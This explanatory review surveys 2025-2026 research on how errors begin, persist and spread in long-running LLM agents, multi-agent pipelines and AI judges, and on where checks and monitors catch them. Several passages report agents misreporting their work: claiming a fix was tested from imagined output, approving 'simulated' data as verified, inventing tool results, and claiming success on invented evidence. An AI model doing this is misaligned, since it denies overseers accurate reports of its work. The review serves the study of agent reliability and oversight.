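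Sinha and colleagues also prompted models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step in this test, improved at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than before. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often made errors in the check itself, sometimes arithmetic mistakes in the recalculation.

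Majority voting helped little. At each turn, Gemma3 12B gave several answers, and the most common one counted. Together, the answers used about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have. One reason for the small benefit may be that all the answers at a turn depended on the same history.

The paper's ranking of 2025 models is now mostly of historical interest. It measured how many additions a thinking model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. Because the test used only one turn, there were no answers from earlier turns to cause self-conditioning.

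### Failed runs from three agent benchmarks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that the following shares of failures were "similar to self-conditioning":

| Benchmark | Type of task | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text-based world | 48% |
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated website | 33% |
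| GAIA | Questions for a general-purpose assistant | 20% |

They searched the annotations for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. One WebShop agent, for example, repeatedly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results.

This is much weaker evidence than the sums provide. Nobody changed the history in these runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because it didn't know what else to do. Some of the failures also look more like ordinary error propagation. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished a subtask can plan from that belief without making new mistakes at a higher rate. Sinha and colleagues also point out that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in these tasks is correct.

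### A ledger with three separate scores

A single score per turn can't show which part of the work is failing. In October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three parts of a 400-step task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, received one record at a time, each containing a code, two numbers and a random token. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, then the code, the sum of the two numbers and the token. If the code had already appeared, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. Its answers stayed in the conversation.

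The three parts behaved quite differently over 20 runs:

- The chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.
- The chance of a first mistake in processing the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data do not rule out a doubling.
- The counter was right in all 8,000 steps.

A second machine gave similar results. Much of the rise in duplicate errors can be explained without self-conditioning. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often in the second half of the run than in the first. The late mistakes were mainly misses on codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and new codes wrongly marked as duplicates. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, but that comparison rests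 on five late errors per machine.

The counter stayed accurate where the running sum failed, which Serval attributes to easier arithmetic, since the counter only goes up by one. In a shorter version of 200 steps, Serval changed one of the model's written counts to ten more than the true value, about halfway through. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each of those later steps would count as correct under step accuracy, so the error propagated without any rise in new mistakes. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

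Extra text was harmful too. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run. So did a list of the codes already seen, even though that list reduced the number of duplicate errors. Serval then tried to repair the counter while the irrelevant text continued, in runs of 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error (of 20) | Lines with a wrong count |
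|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| The correct count before every record | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length before every record | 19 | 43% |
| The correct count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

A single reminder did not reliably correct the errors. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The reminders also came from the experimenter, who knew the right number, whereas a judge can get a comparable correction to its findings only by going back to the evidence.

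### Carrying exact values through 196 tool calls

Serval compares the ledger with an experiment in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026). In that experiment, gpt-oss-120b calculated an MD5 hash, a 128-bit code that a fixed procedure derives from a text. The calculation takes 64 rounds and 196 tool calls. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next and put them in the right order, and a single wrong digit would make the final hash wrong.

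In each round of this experiment, the MD5 model wrote down the round number when passing it to two of the three tools it called. This makes the contrast with the ledger less sharp than in Serval's account, where the model lost track of an implicit round number while the ledger's written counter stayed correct.

Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct. If every call were equally reliable, this 62% success rate would imply about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs never produced a code, and nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, though doing so is somewhat harsh because some were abandoned development runs.

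Pai and Xian traced each wrong result to a single original error that later steps carried forward. Most often, the model had put the four numbers in the wrong order. So one mistake was enough to make the result wrong, without any self-conditioning. The mistakes weren't always random. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, and all seven failed.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools. Taking the majority of three answers removed most of the second copy's arithmetic errors. But even correcting all the arithmetic did not fix a run in which the first copy had mixed up the numbers it was carrying forward.

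The MD5 model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls if its earlier reasoning was missing. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that Qwen3 thinking models did well without theirs. One difference is that a running total can be rebuilt from the words, while the MD5 model must continue from its latest numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MD5 model also failed when the same reasoning appeared in its ordinary replies instead of its dedicated reasoning channel. It may depend on receiving its reasoning in the format it is used to. A developer would have to test whether to keep old reasoning for each model and task.

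### What a judge can and cannot forget

A judge can often rederive a finding from the files, much as a thinking model can recompute the total from the words. But rereading every file for every requirement would take a lot of computation, so in practice a judge reuses its notes. It then depends on those notes, whereas the thinking models in the running-sum task apparently did not depend on their earlier answers.

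A short context window is also riskier for a judge. In the example of the outdated results file, the judge listed two results files in its first step. A window that held only the latest notes would keep the false claim that the finished program scored 93% and drop the list that could have shown it was wrong.

Errors in a running sum are also easy to recognise, because the model can check them against the dictionary. But a false assumption in a judge's history can look sound. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if self-conditioning depends on a history that looks unreliable, such an assumption might cause few new mistakes and still spread to every verdict that relies on it.

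The closest experiment on judges varied the balance of earlier verdicts rather than their correctness. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. Later verdicts shifted towards the earlier majority by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much when the model was initially unsure. Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50. The models did not investigate, and the Gemini models ran with little or no thinking.

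This resembles the second explanation for the memory result on DevAI, in which correct passes made the judge too likely to pass later requirements. In Temkit's test, however, a run of "no" verdicts had the stronger effect. Researchers who plant wrong verdicts in a judge's history would therefore have to keep the share of passes constant, or they could mistake this bias for self-conditioning. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item, which is easy when the items are unrelated but harder when one requirement depends on another.

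Thinking may not protect a judge that can see an earlier verdict. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges a low earlier score, DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, lowered its own score by about 0.27 on a five-point scale. Asking a judge to reason step by step did not reduce the effect in their tests either. The earlier score supposedly came from a previous evaluation, so this isn't a direct test of self-conditioning.

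Cleaning the history can even do harm if a mistake has consequences outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that filled in a plan by looking up values. They saved 319 runs two thirds of the way through the task, after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had another model take over and measured how many of the next few values were correct at the end. With the original history, 50% were correct. This fell to 44% when they rewrote the history to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

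A judge that saves its verdicts in a table could run into the same problem, because deleting a mistake from the conversation would not remove it from the table. About three quarters of the honest note's benefit came from the value it named, so a judge that learns its verdict on one requirement was wrong may still need to be told which others to revisit.

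## Errors planted in staged pipelines: how many reach the end

An early error often changes form in later stages. In the example of the outdated results file, a wrong number became a passed requirement, and a reviewer who saw only the passed requirement could not have spotted the error. Two experiments from 2026 planted known errors in multi-stage work and tracked them to the end. Both studied agents doing ordinary tasks, so the results apply to judges only by inference.

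### One wrong argument in the first tool call

AgentProp-Bench has 2,000 tasks about weather, calendars, medical records and general knowledge, plus 300 about shopping. Agents solve all but the general knowledge tasks with simulated tools, such as one that returns the forecast for a city. To plant an error, the software changes one argument in the agent's first tool call before the call runs. The new value is wrong but valid, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's ID or a date 180 days off. The agent then receives the result and continues the task.

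Something similar happened to the judge that opened Monday's results file. The tool gives a correct answer about the wrong thing and shows no error message.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) estimates that one planted error raises the share of wrong final answers by 22 percentage points. An earlier version, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (April 2026), tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and reported that a planted error led to a wrong final answer about 62% of the time. The later version withdraws that figure.

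### What a kappa of 0.43 does to the estimate

The April version compared two automatic scorers with one person's labels on 100 runs. One scorer looked for words from the reference answer, and the other took the majority verdict of three language models. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the agreement they would reach by labelling at random, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These are the counts for the panel of three models:

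| | Human: right | Human: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: right | 19 | 6 |
| Panel: wrong | 19 | 56 |

The panel and the human agreed on 75 of the 100 runs. The panel accepted 25% of the answers and the human 38%, so chance agreement would be 56% (0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.62). This gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.43, which is conventionally considered moderate agreement. Word matching had a kappa of only 0.049.

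The panel rejected 90% of the answers that the human rejected, but also half of those the human accepted, so its rejection rate hides much of the effect of a planted error. If a planted error raised the true error rate by 22 points, the panel's rejection rate would rise by only about 9 points (22 × (0.90 − 0.50)), because the panel would have rejected half of the affected answers anyway.

The April version tried to correct for this. The panel had rejected 78% of the answers in 158 runs that the paper classed as visibly affected by the planted error, and the correction lowered this to about 62%. But the correction assumes that 75% of the answers the panel rejects, and 24% of those it accepts, are really wrong, so the corrected rate for any model must be between 24% and 75%. It also halves the differences between models. The panel's rejection rates ranged from 43% to 97%, while the corrected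 rates range from 46% to 73%.

The later version describes two problems that no such correction could fix. To count as affected, a run needed either a tool error or an answer that word matching had marked wrong. This rule mostly selected runs in which the planted value never reached a working tool. The reference answers also described the task without answering it, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so neither the models nor the human could use them to tell whether a temperature was right.

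Three annotators later labelled the same 100 runs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.877. Gurram then compared their majority labels with those of a program that checked the correct tool results. In 18 disagreements, the tool results supported the program 16 times and the annotators never, with two cases unclear. Raters who share a poor reference can have a high kappa and still be wrong.

### The same tasks with and without the error

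The program checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, left the data in the right state and reported only values that the correct results support. Gurram used it to compare 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. Both runs in a pair used the same task and model, but only one contained the planted error.

The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The table shows how much of this increase other scorers would have found in the same pairs. The last column covers the 376 pairs in which the run with the planted error made at least one tool call and no call failed validation.

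| Scorer | Increase in wrong outcomes, all pairs | Increase where tool calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Program using correct tool results | 22.0 points | 44.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| Panel of three models | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Word matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

Word matching even suggests that planting errors helps, since an answer about the wrong city still contains words from the reference.

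Of the 516 tasks that agents got right without the planted error, they got 286 (55%) wrong with it. Another 47 tasks went from wrong to right, so some of the changes are noise between runs. Where the tool calls ran cleanly, 67% of the tasks that had been right went wrong. This figure better reflects what happens when a wrong value takes effect, but the comparison is less reliable because those runs were selected after the error was planted.

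Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 cases, they never repeated the call with the right argument. The reported values were still acceptable in 22 of these, so the scoring is a little strict. In another 39 cases, the agent declined to answer, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

Five models had increases of 25 to 36 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was only 2.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.6. Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error. It usually wrote a tool call and a made-up answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. The April version had reported that Gemini rejected 95% of the planted errors. Researchers testing judges could make the same mistake, because a judge that never opens a file can seem to reject the errors in it.

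*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes another case in which the scoring method determines the result. If every later call must match a fixed reference, an agent that has received a wrong value can't produce the expected values, so it always appears unable to recover. The paper recommends crediting a call that continues correctly from the value the agent has, much as step accuracy does in the running-sum experiment.

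### A monitor that withholds answers

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* also tested a simple safeguard that withholds the agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini but did not change significantly with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The improvement comes mostly from answering less often. A withheld answer doesn't count as wrong, and the monitor withheld a third of them. Gurram later calculated that withholding the same number at random would have lowered the rate to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. Even those points depend on word matching. Under the stricter program, the agent without the monitor got 100 of the 186 tasks with withheld answers wrong, fewer than the 130 expected by chance.

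The monitor's rule about tool errors also did not help detect planted errors. It fired on 3.2% of runs with a valid but wrong argument and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. Gurram suggests comparing each executed argument with the user's request, but has not properly tested this. Similarly, a judge could check whether the file it opened comes from the version of the program it is supposed to assess.

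### From a false figure to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false numbers through four agents that write financial reports. They presented the work at an ICML 2026 workshop. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it, and they illustrate the process with a false figure for Boeing's costs:

| State of the error | Agent | What happens to the figure |
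|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Researcher, who copies figures from company filings | Costs appear as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion |
| Derived figure | Analyst, who calculates changes and ratios | Costs have risen by 8.3% |
| Narrative | Writer, who produces the prose | Boeing faces rising costs because of supply problems |
| Invisible | Reviewer, who checks consistency without the filings | The reviewer approves the analysis |

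The experimenters changed 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program with access to the true figures flagged 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. Together, GPT-4o and the program missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report.

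Some of those missed errors may no longer have been in the text. In a separate pipeline run without any checks, about 39% of the planted figures had disappeared by the end. But the report could still contain a growth rate calculated from a missing figure, which a search for the original number wouldn't find. Singh and Pawar also give no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, which matters because an auditor that flagged everything would have found every error.

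### Multiplying the escape rates

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar put a checking program, which they call a gate, after each of the first three agents. Each gate compares figures with reference values and passes corrections to the next agent. The three gates failed to flag 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of planted errors, respectively.

They treat the pipeline as a first-order Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. The chance of escaping all three gates is then

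0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

At the measured escape rates, about 85 of the 346 planted errors would pass the first gate, 41 would also pass the second, and 37 would pass all three, but 56 (16.2%) were still in the final reports. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to gates missing errors because of rounding and format changes, but the measured escape rates already include those misses.

Their gate counts show that the assumption is wrong. If it held, the second and third gates would have caught about 48 of the 85 errors that the first gate missed. They caught five, leaving 80 that no gate flagged, more than twice the predicted 37. Only 56 remained because some of these figures later dropped out of the text. All three gates match numbers in much the same way, so a figure that one gate can't match will probably get past the others too.

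The results without gates also depend on history. Among errors that GPT-4o or the program found at both the second and third stages, 2 of 250 went undetected at the fourth. Among those missed at the second stage but found at the third, 11 of 13 did. (These counts omit two errors whose histories the paper doesn't list.)

The 89.3% escape rate is also misleading because it counts figures that were no longer in the text. The last column below divides the number of figures each gate caught by the number still present, assuming a gate can flag only figures that are in the text.

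| Gate | Planted figures still in the text | Flagged, out of all planted | Flagged, out of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Detection does get harder once the figures are in prose, but the claim that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable by then doesn't follow.

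A developer who runs three successive AI checks should therefore be wary of multiplying their miss rates, especially if all three use the same model and evidence. Predictions of propagation may be more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how often errors get through. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) predicts propagation from the responses of individual agents in ten domains. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured ones, but the average error in the predicted values reached 0.49 in one domain.

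### Where to put a check

The share of planted figures that reached the final report was 16.2% with gates after the first three agents, 58.4% with a single check at the end, and 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back.

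Singh and Pawar also recommend investing in the first gate before the others, since it flagged 261 of the 266 errors that any gate flagged. But the analyst often ignored its corrections. The second gate flagged 179 errors, at least 174 of which the first gate had already flagged. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from repeating the correction, and they didn't test the first gate alone. In 87 of the 266 cases, the pipeline removed the wrong figure without supplying the right one.

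Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-ProVe*, tested the placement of checks without planting errors. They used six systems in which several agents work together on maths contest problems (AIME) or questions for a general assistant (GAIA). At each checkpoint, the system produced three candidates, and a verifier chose which one to continue with. The checkpoint came either after each agent's output or after a full round of work. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the average scores across the six systems were:

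| Benchmark | No checks | After each agent | After each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.3% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 55.9% | 58.8% | 57.0% |
| GAIA | 18.8% | 22.5% | 23.1% |

Checking after each agent did better in nine of the 18 comparisons, and checking after each round did better in the other nine. The best choice depended on the system and the task. In the MAS-Zero system, checks after each agent raised the AIME 2025 score from 35.6% to 42.2%, while checks after each round lowered it to 27.8%. Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking does not consistently help. With this verifier it helped in most cases, but the scores varied a lot between repeated runs. Reward models, which give a score without an explanation, usually did worse.

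Venkataramani and colleagues also varied what the verifier could see. According to their ICML 2026 slides, a verifier that saw only the current step often did about as well as one that saw the full history. For two systems with long histories, summarizing the history improved accuracy and greatly reduced token use. Checks mainly made the systems more reliable on problems they could already solve, and rarely helped them solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

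The design may explain part of this, because all three candidates at a checkpoint continue from the same history. An early error in that history affects all of them and gives the verifier little reason to prefer one. This problem doesn't arise for a judge that assesses a single piece of work, and the AgentEval judge seemed to benefit from seeing relevant earlier outputs. For a judge, a summary of the history is probably a reasonable default if it keeps the source of each finding, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

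### The 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold figures

Discussions of central checking often cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinates them. Kim and colleagues define these figures as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

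A separate measure for wrong answers divides the multi-agent system's error rate by the single agent's, and it comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3. This ratio could not have reached 17.2 in these tests. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the single agent would have had to fail less than 6% of the time. On the workplace tasks, for example, single agents failed 37% of the time.

Kim and colleagues write that individual mistakes "cascade to the final output", which is confusing because the independent agents never communicate and the system simply joins their outputs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes both figures beside a theorem that the ratio of failure probabilities can't exceed the number of agents. Under that theorem, an amplification of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. Neither figure measures the share of errors that a central check would catch.

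## Ninety-five failed agent runs: where errors began and whether anyone noticed

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs from teams of AI agents to see where the agents' own mistakes began and whether anyone noticed them. Experiments with planted errors show only how far a mistake can travel. Most of the errors began early, and most runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, so applying these findings to AI judges requires inference. The cases closest to judging are 44 runs in which a checking step approved something wrong.

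### One run, field by field

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which agents answered research questions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected these runs for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. In 59 of the 88, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for the question. The other 29 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web or read files. CaptainAgent runs have at most ten steps, while Magentic-One runs can have 130. The remaining seven runs come from MAD, a collection that accompanies MAST, a list of 14 ways agent teams fail.

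For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded how the error entered, how it spread and what the agents did about it. Their example is a published run by HyperAgent, a team of agents that repairs software. The task was to fix a bug in a plotting library, where a slider blocked the other controls in its window. After the planner's change, the executor agent wrote and ran a test script. The script opened an interactive window, so its only output was a message about fonts. The executor noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand. In its report, it still listed the steps of an interaction and concluded that the problem was solved, but ended by calling the output "just an example". The planner declared the fix tested and ended the task.

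| Field | What it captures | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the error entered | The executor's report mixed imagined output with a real observation |
| Spread | How later steps carried it | The planner treated the report as a test result |
| Contrary evidence | Anything that contradicted the error before the failure showed | The font message and the executor's own caveat |
| Detection | Whether an agent or tool flagged a problem | The executor gave a caveat, but the planner dropped it |
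| Response | What the agents did about it | Nothing |
| Symptom | Where the failure showed | The planner accepted an untested fix as tested |

Hidden tests on the final code would show whether the fix worked, but not that the team had skipped its own test. A judge that read only the planner's last message would probably also conclude that the team had run the test.

### How early the errors began

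In the 88 Who&When runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through the run, which is about the second step of a ten-step run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the origin, or 67% of the run's length.

Across the 95 runs, 34 errors began while the agents were carrying out a plan, 24 while they were deliberating, and 13 when the team received its task. In 71 runs, the first error was in the agents' picture of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. Wang and colleagues classed 40 origins as wrong decisions, 25 as fabrications (of facts, lookups or checks) and ten as misread or dropped observations.

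Tracing a failure back to its origin favours early steps, so early origins don't show that agents make the most errors at the start. If a run contains three or four errors at random points, and any of them would ruin it, the median position of the first is between 16% and 21% of the way through the run, even if the error rate never changes. The early origins are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that accuracy falls in the last third of long runs.

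In 40 of the 88 runs, the origin matched the step that the human experts had marked as decisive. In 37 it came earlier, by a median of three steps, and in 11 it came later. The earlier origins were usually in a plan or fact sheet containing a wrong assumption, which the agent then acted on at the marked step.

Part of this difference may come from the labelling rules. Zhang and colleagues told their experts to choose the agent responsible and then that agent's first mistake. An expert who blamed the web-browsing agent therefore couldn't choose a false assumption in the orchestrator's plan. The experts were also unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined some of these runs and found that uncertain labels were a major reason models disagreed with the experts. So the 37 runs show that errors can start before the step a person would blame, but not necessarily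 that the experts were wrong.

### Timing in two studies of coding agents

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 coding-agent runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. The runs covered 89 command-line tasks, seven models and three agent frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs by continuing each run many times from earlier points and estimating the chance of success from each point.

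| Study | Failed runs | Event | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 88 | The error behind the failure enters | 18% of the run |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | The agent makes the error that decides the outcome | Step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* | 47 | The agent loses the task, judging by repeated continuations | 28% of the run |

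The decisive error in the second row may not be the first error in the run, so first errors could come even earlier. But all three methods place the event in roughly the first quarter of the run, despite their different tasks and definitions.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the first visible sign of trouble appeared at a median of about step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Like the judge that opened Monday's results file, this agent was mistaken about what it was looking at, and nothing in the next few steps exposed the error.

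Unverified assumptions of this kind caused 31% of the decisive errors, while misread output caused only 4%. The *AJ-Bench* judge failed mostly by misreading output, so the typical early error may differ for judges.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the run contradicted the error before the failure showed. In 32 of those 68, that evidence was already there when the error occurred.

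| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the 68 runs. The published counts leave one run unexplained. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The judges that deferred to a false verdict behaved similarly.

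In the other 27 runs, nothing contradicted the error, so rereading the history would not have helped. Contrary evidence had more chance to appear in long runs. It appeared in 26 of the 29 Magentic-One runs but only 38 of the 59 CaptainAgent runs.

The 88% figure also depends on hindsight. The annotator knew that each run had failed and could search the record for a contradiction, whereas the agents had less reason to look. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often a run contains apparent evidence against a correct belief. Designers would need to know this before making a judge treat every contradiction as a reason to revise its conclusion.

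An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the flag came from the agent that had erred or its orchestrator. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt but nobody followed it up. The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in another form.

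The records contain no complete repairs because each one follows an error that led to the run's failure, which excludes any error the agents fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where the origin came after the experts' decisive step, the agents had repaired the mistake at that step and then failed because of another one.

Some runs also ended before the agents could recover. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the experiment's software supplied a final answer that no agent had produced. Across all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, Wang and colleagues found 25 such answers, each supplied after the model provider's content filter caused a crash. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent.

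Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because for failed runs it counts only responses made before the point after which the run never recovered. The median for that point was about step 12, earlier than the median first error signal, so many failed runs had little to respond to in time.

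### Forty-four checks that approved wrong work

Wang and colleagues gave 44 runs the MAST label "incorrect verification", meaning a verifier approved something it should have rejected. They name three things such a verifier might have needed to inspect: the source of a claim, the real state behind a belief, and the user's original task. The table matches these three things to the five kinds of origin, which takes some interpretation.

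| How the error began | Runs with a wrong approval | All runs with this origin | What the checker would have had to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | 40 | The evidence for the decision, beyond the inputs the agent had used |
| Fabrication | 16 | 25 | The page, file or tool result behind the claimed fact |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | 8 | The user's original request, to see whether the team had the right task |
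| Misread observation | 4 | 10 | The original output, instead of the agent's account of it |
| Defective brief | 2 | 4 | The brief itself, compared with what the user needed |

In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Even a careful checker that sees only this version may approve an answer that fits it but doesn't address the original task.

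Fabrications led to a wrong approval in 64% of cases, and wrong decisions led to one in 40%. The samples are small, and the figures don't show how many runs had a proper check. They show that telling a judge to "verify again" is too vague, since the same label covers errors that require quite different evidence.

The label also doesn't mean that a run is bound to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to both failed and successful runs of investigation agents:

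| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Wrong approvals are strongly associated with failure, but for two of the three models they also appear in around half of the successful runs, which you can't see from a sample of failures alone.

A log with many checks is weak evidence that the work is sound. In 28% of the failed coding runs, agents spent most of their remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 26%, they claimed success based on invented evidence, usually after the run was past recovery.

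### Why restoring an earlier state was often not enough

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. This could work when an agent has misread a page, because it can read the page again. But in 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the researchers expect a restored agent to repeat it. In the other four, the error had also spread to state that the agent shared with others.

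The estimate of 35 could be too low, because a model may produce a better plan on its second attempt. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the failed runs came from tasks that the agent normally solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so a fresh start would often have succeeded. The estimate could also be too high, because in 34 of the 95 runs a second, independent error also propagated to the failure, so undoing the first would not necessarily have saved the run.

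Something must also notice the error before anyone can undo it. This is presumably why saved checkpoints appear in only one run's list of controls that would have reached the error. The main alternatives were:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
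| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

These are judgments from reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The figure for an independent judge adds little to the finding that 68 runs contained contrary evidence. It depends on the judge recognising that evidence and acting on it, which the agents rarely did.

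Zhao and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to measuring what a judge would catch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 coding runs, without knowing how they ended, and decided whether each had passed the point after which it did not recover. It recognised 18% of the cases that had passed this point when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the task's requirements. When it flagged a case, it was correct about 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they reached that point.

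This monitor could not open files or run commands, and its task was harder than checking whether the log contains a contradiction. The result still suggests that an independent judge would catch far fewer than 70 of the 95 errors, at least if it only reads. Seeing the requirements raised the monitor's detection rate for false assumptions from 15% to 32%, which supports fixing the task's terms at the start.

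*DoVer* tested interventions by changing the orchestrator's messages in failed Magentic-One runs and resuming them from that point. This turned 18% to 28% of the failures into successes.

### A model judge behind the counts

The study of the 95 runs itself relies on a model judge. One instance of Claude annotated each run, following a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of the records. The fields also depend on one another, so a single early mistake could distort the whole record. If the annotator picks the wrong origin, it will look for contrary evidence and responses to the wrong error.

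Every step in a record cites a line in the log, so readers can check it. The origins were also within one step of the experts' decisive steps in 59% of the Who&When runs (66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs). This is modest support, and a random guess in a ten-step run would land within one step nearly 30% of the time.

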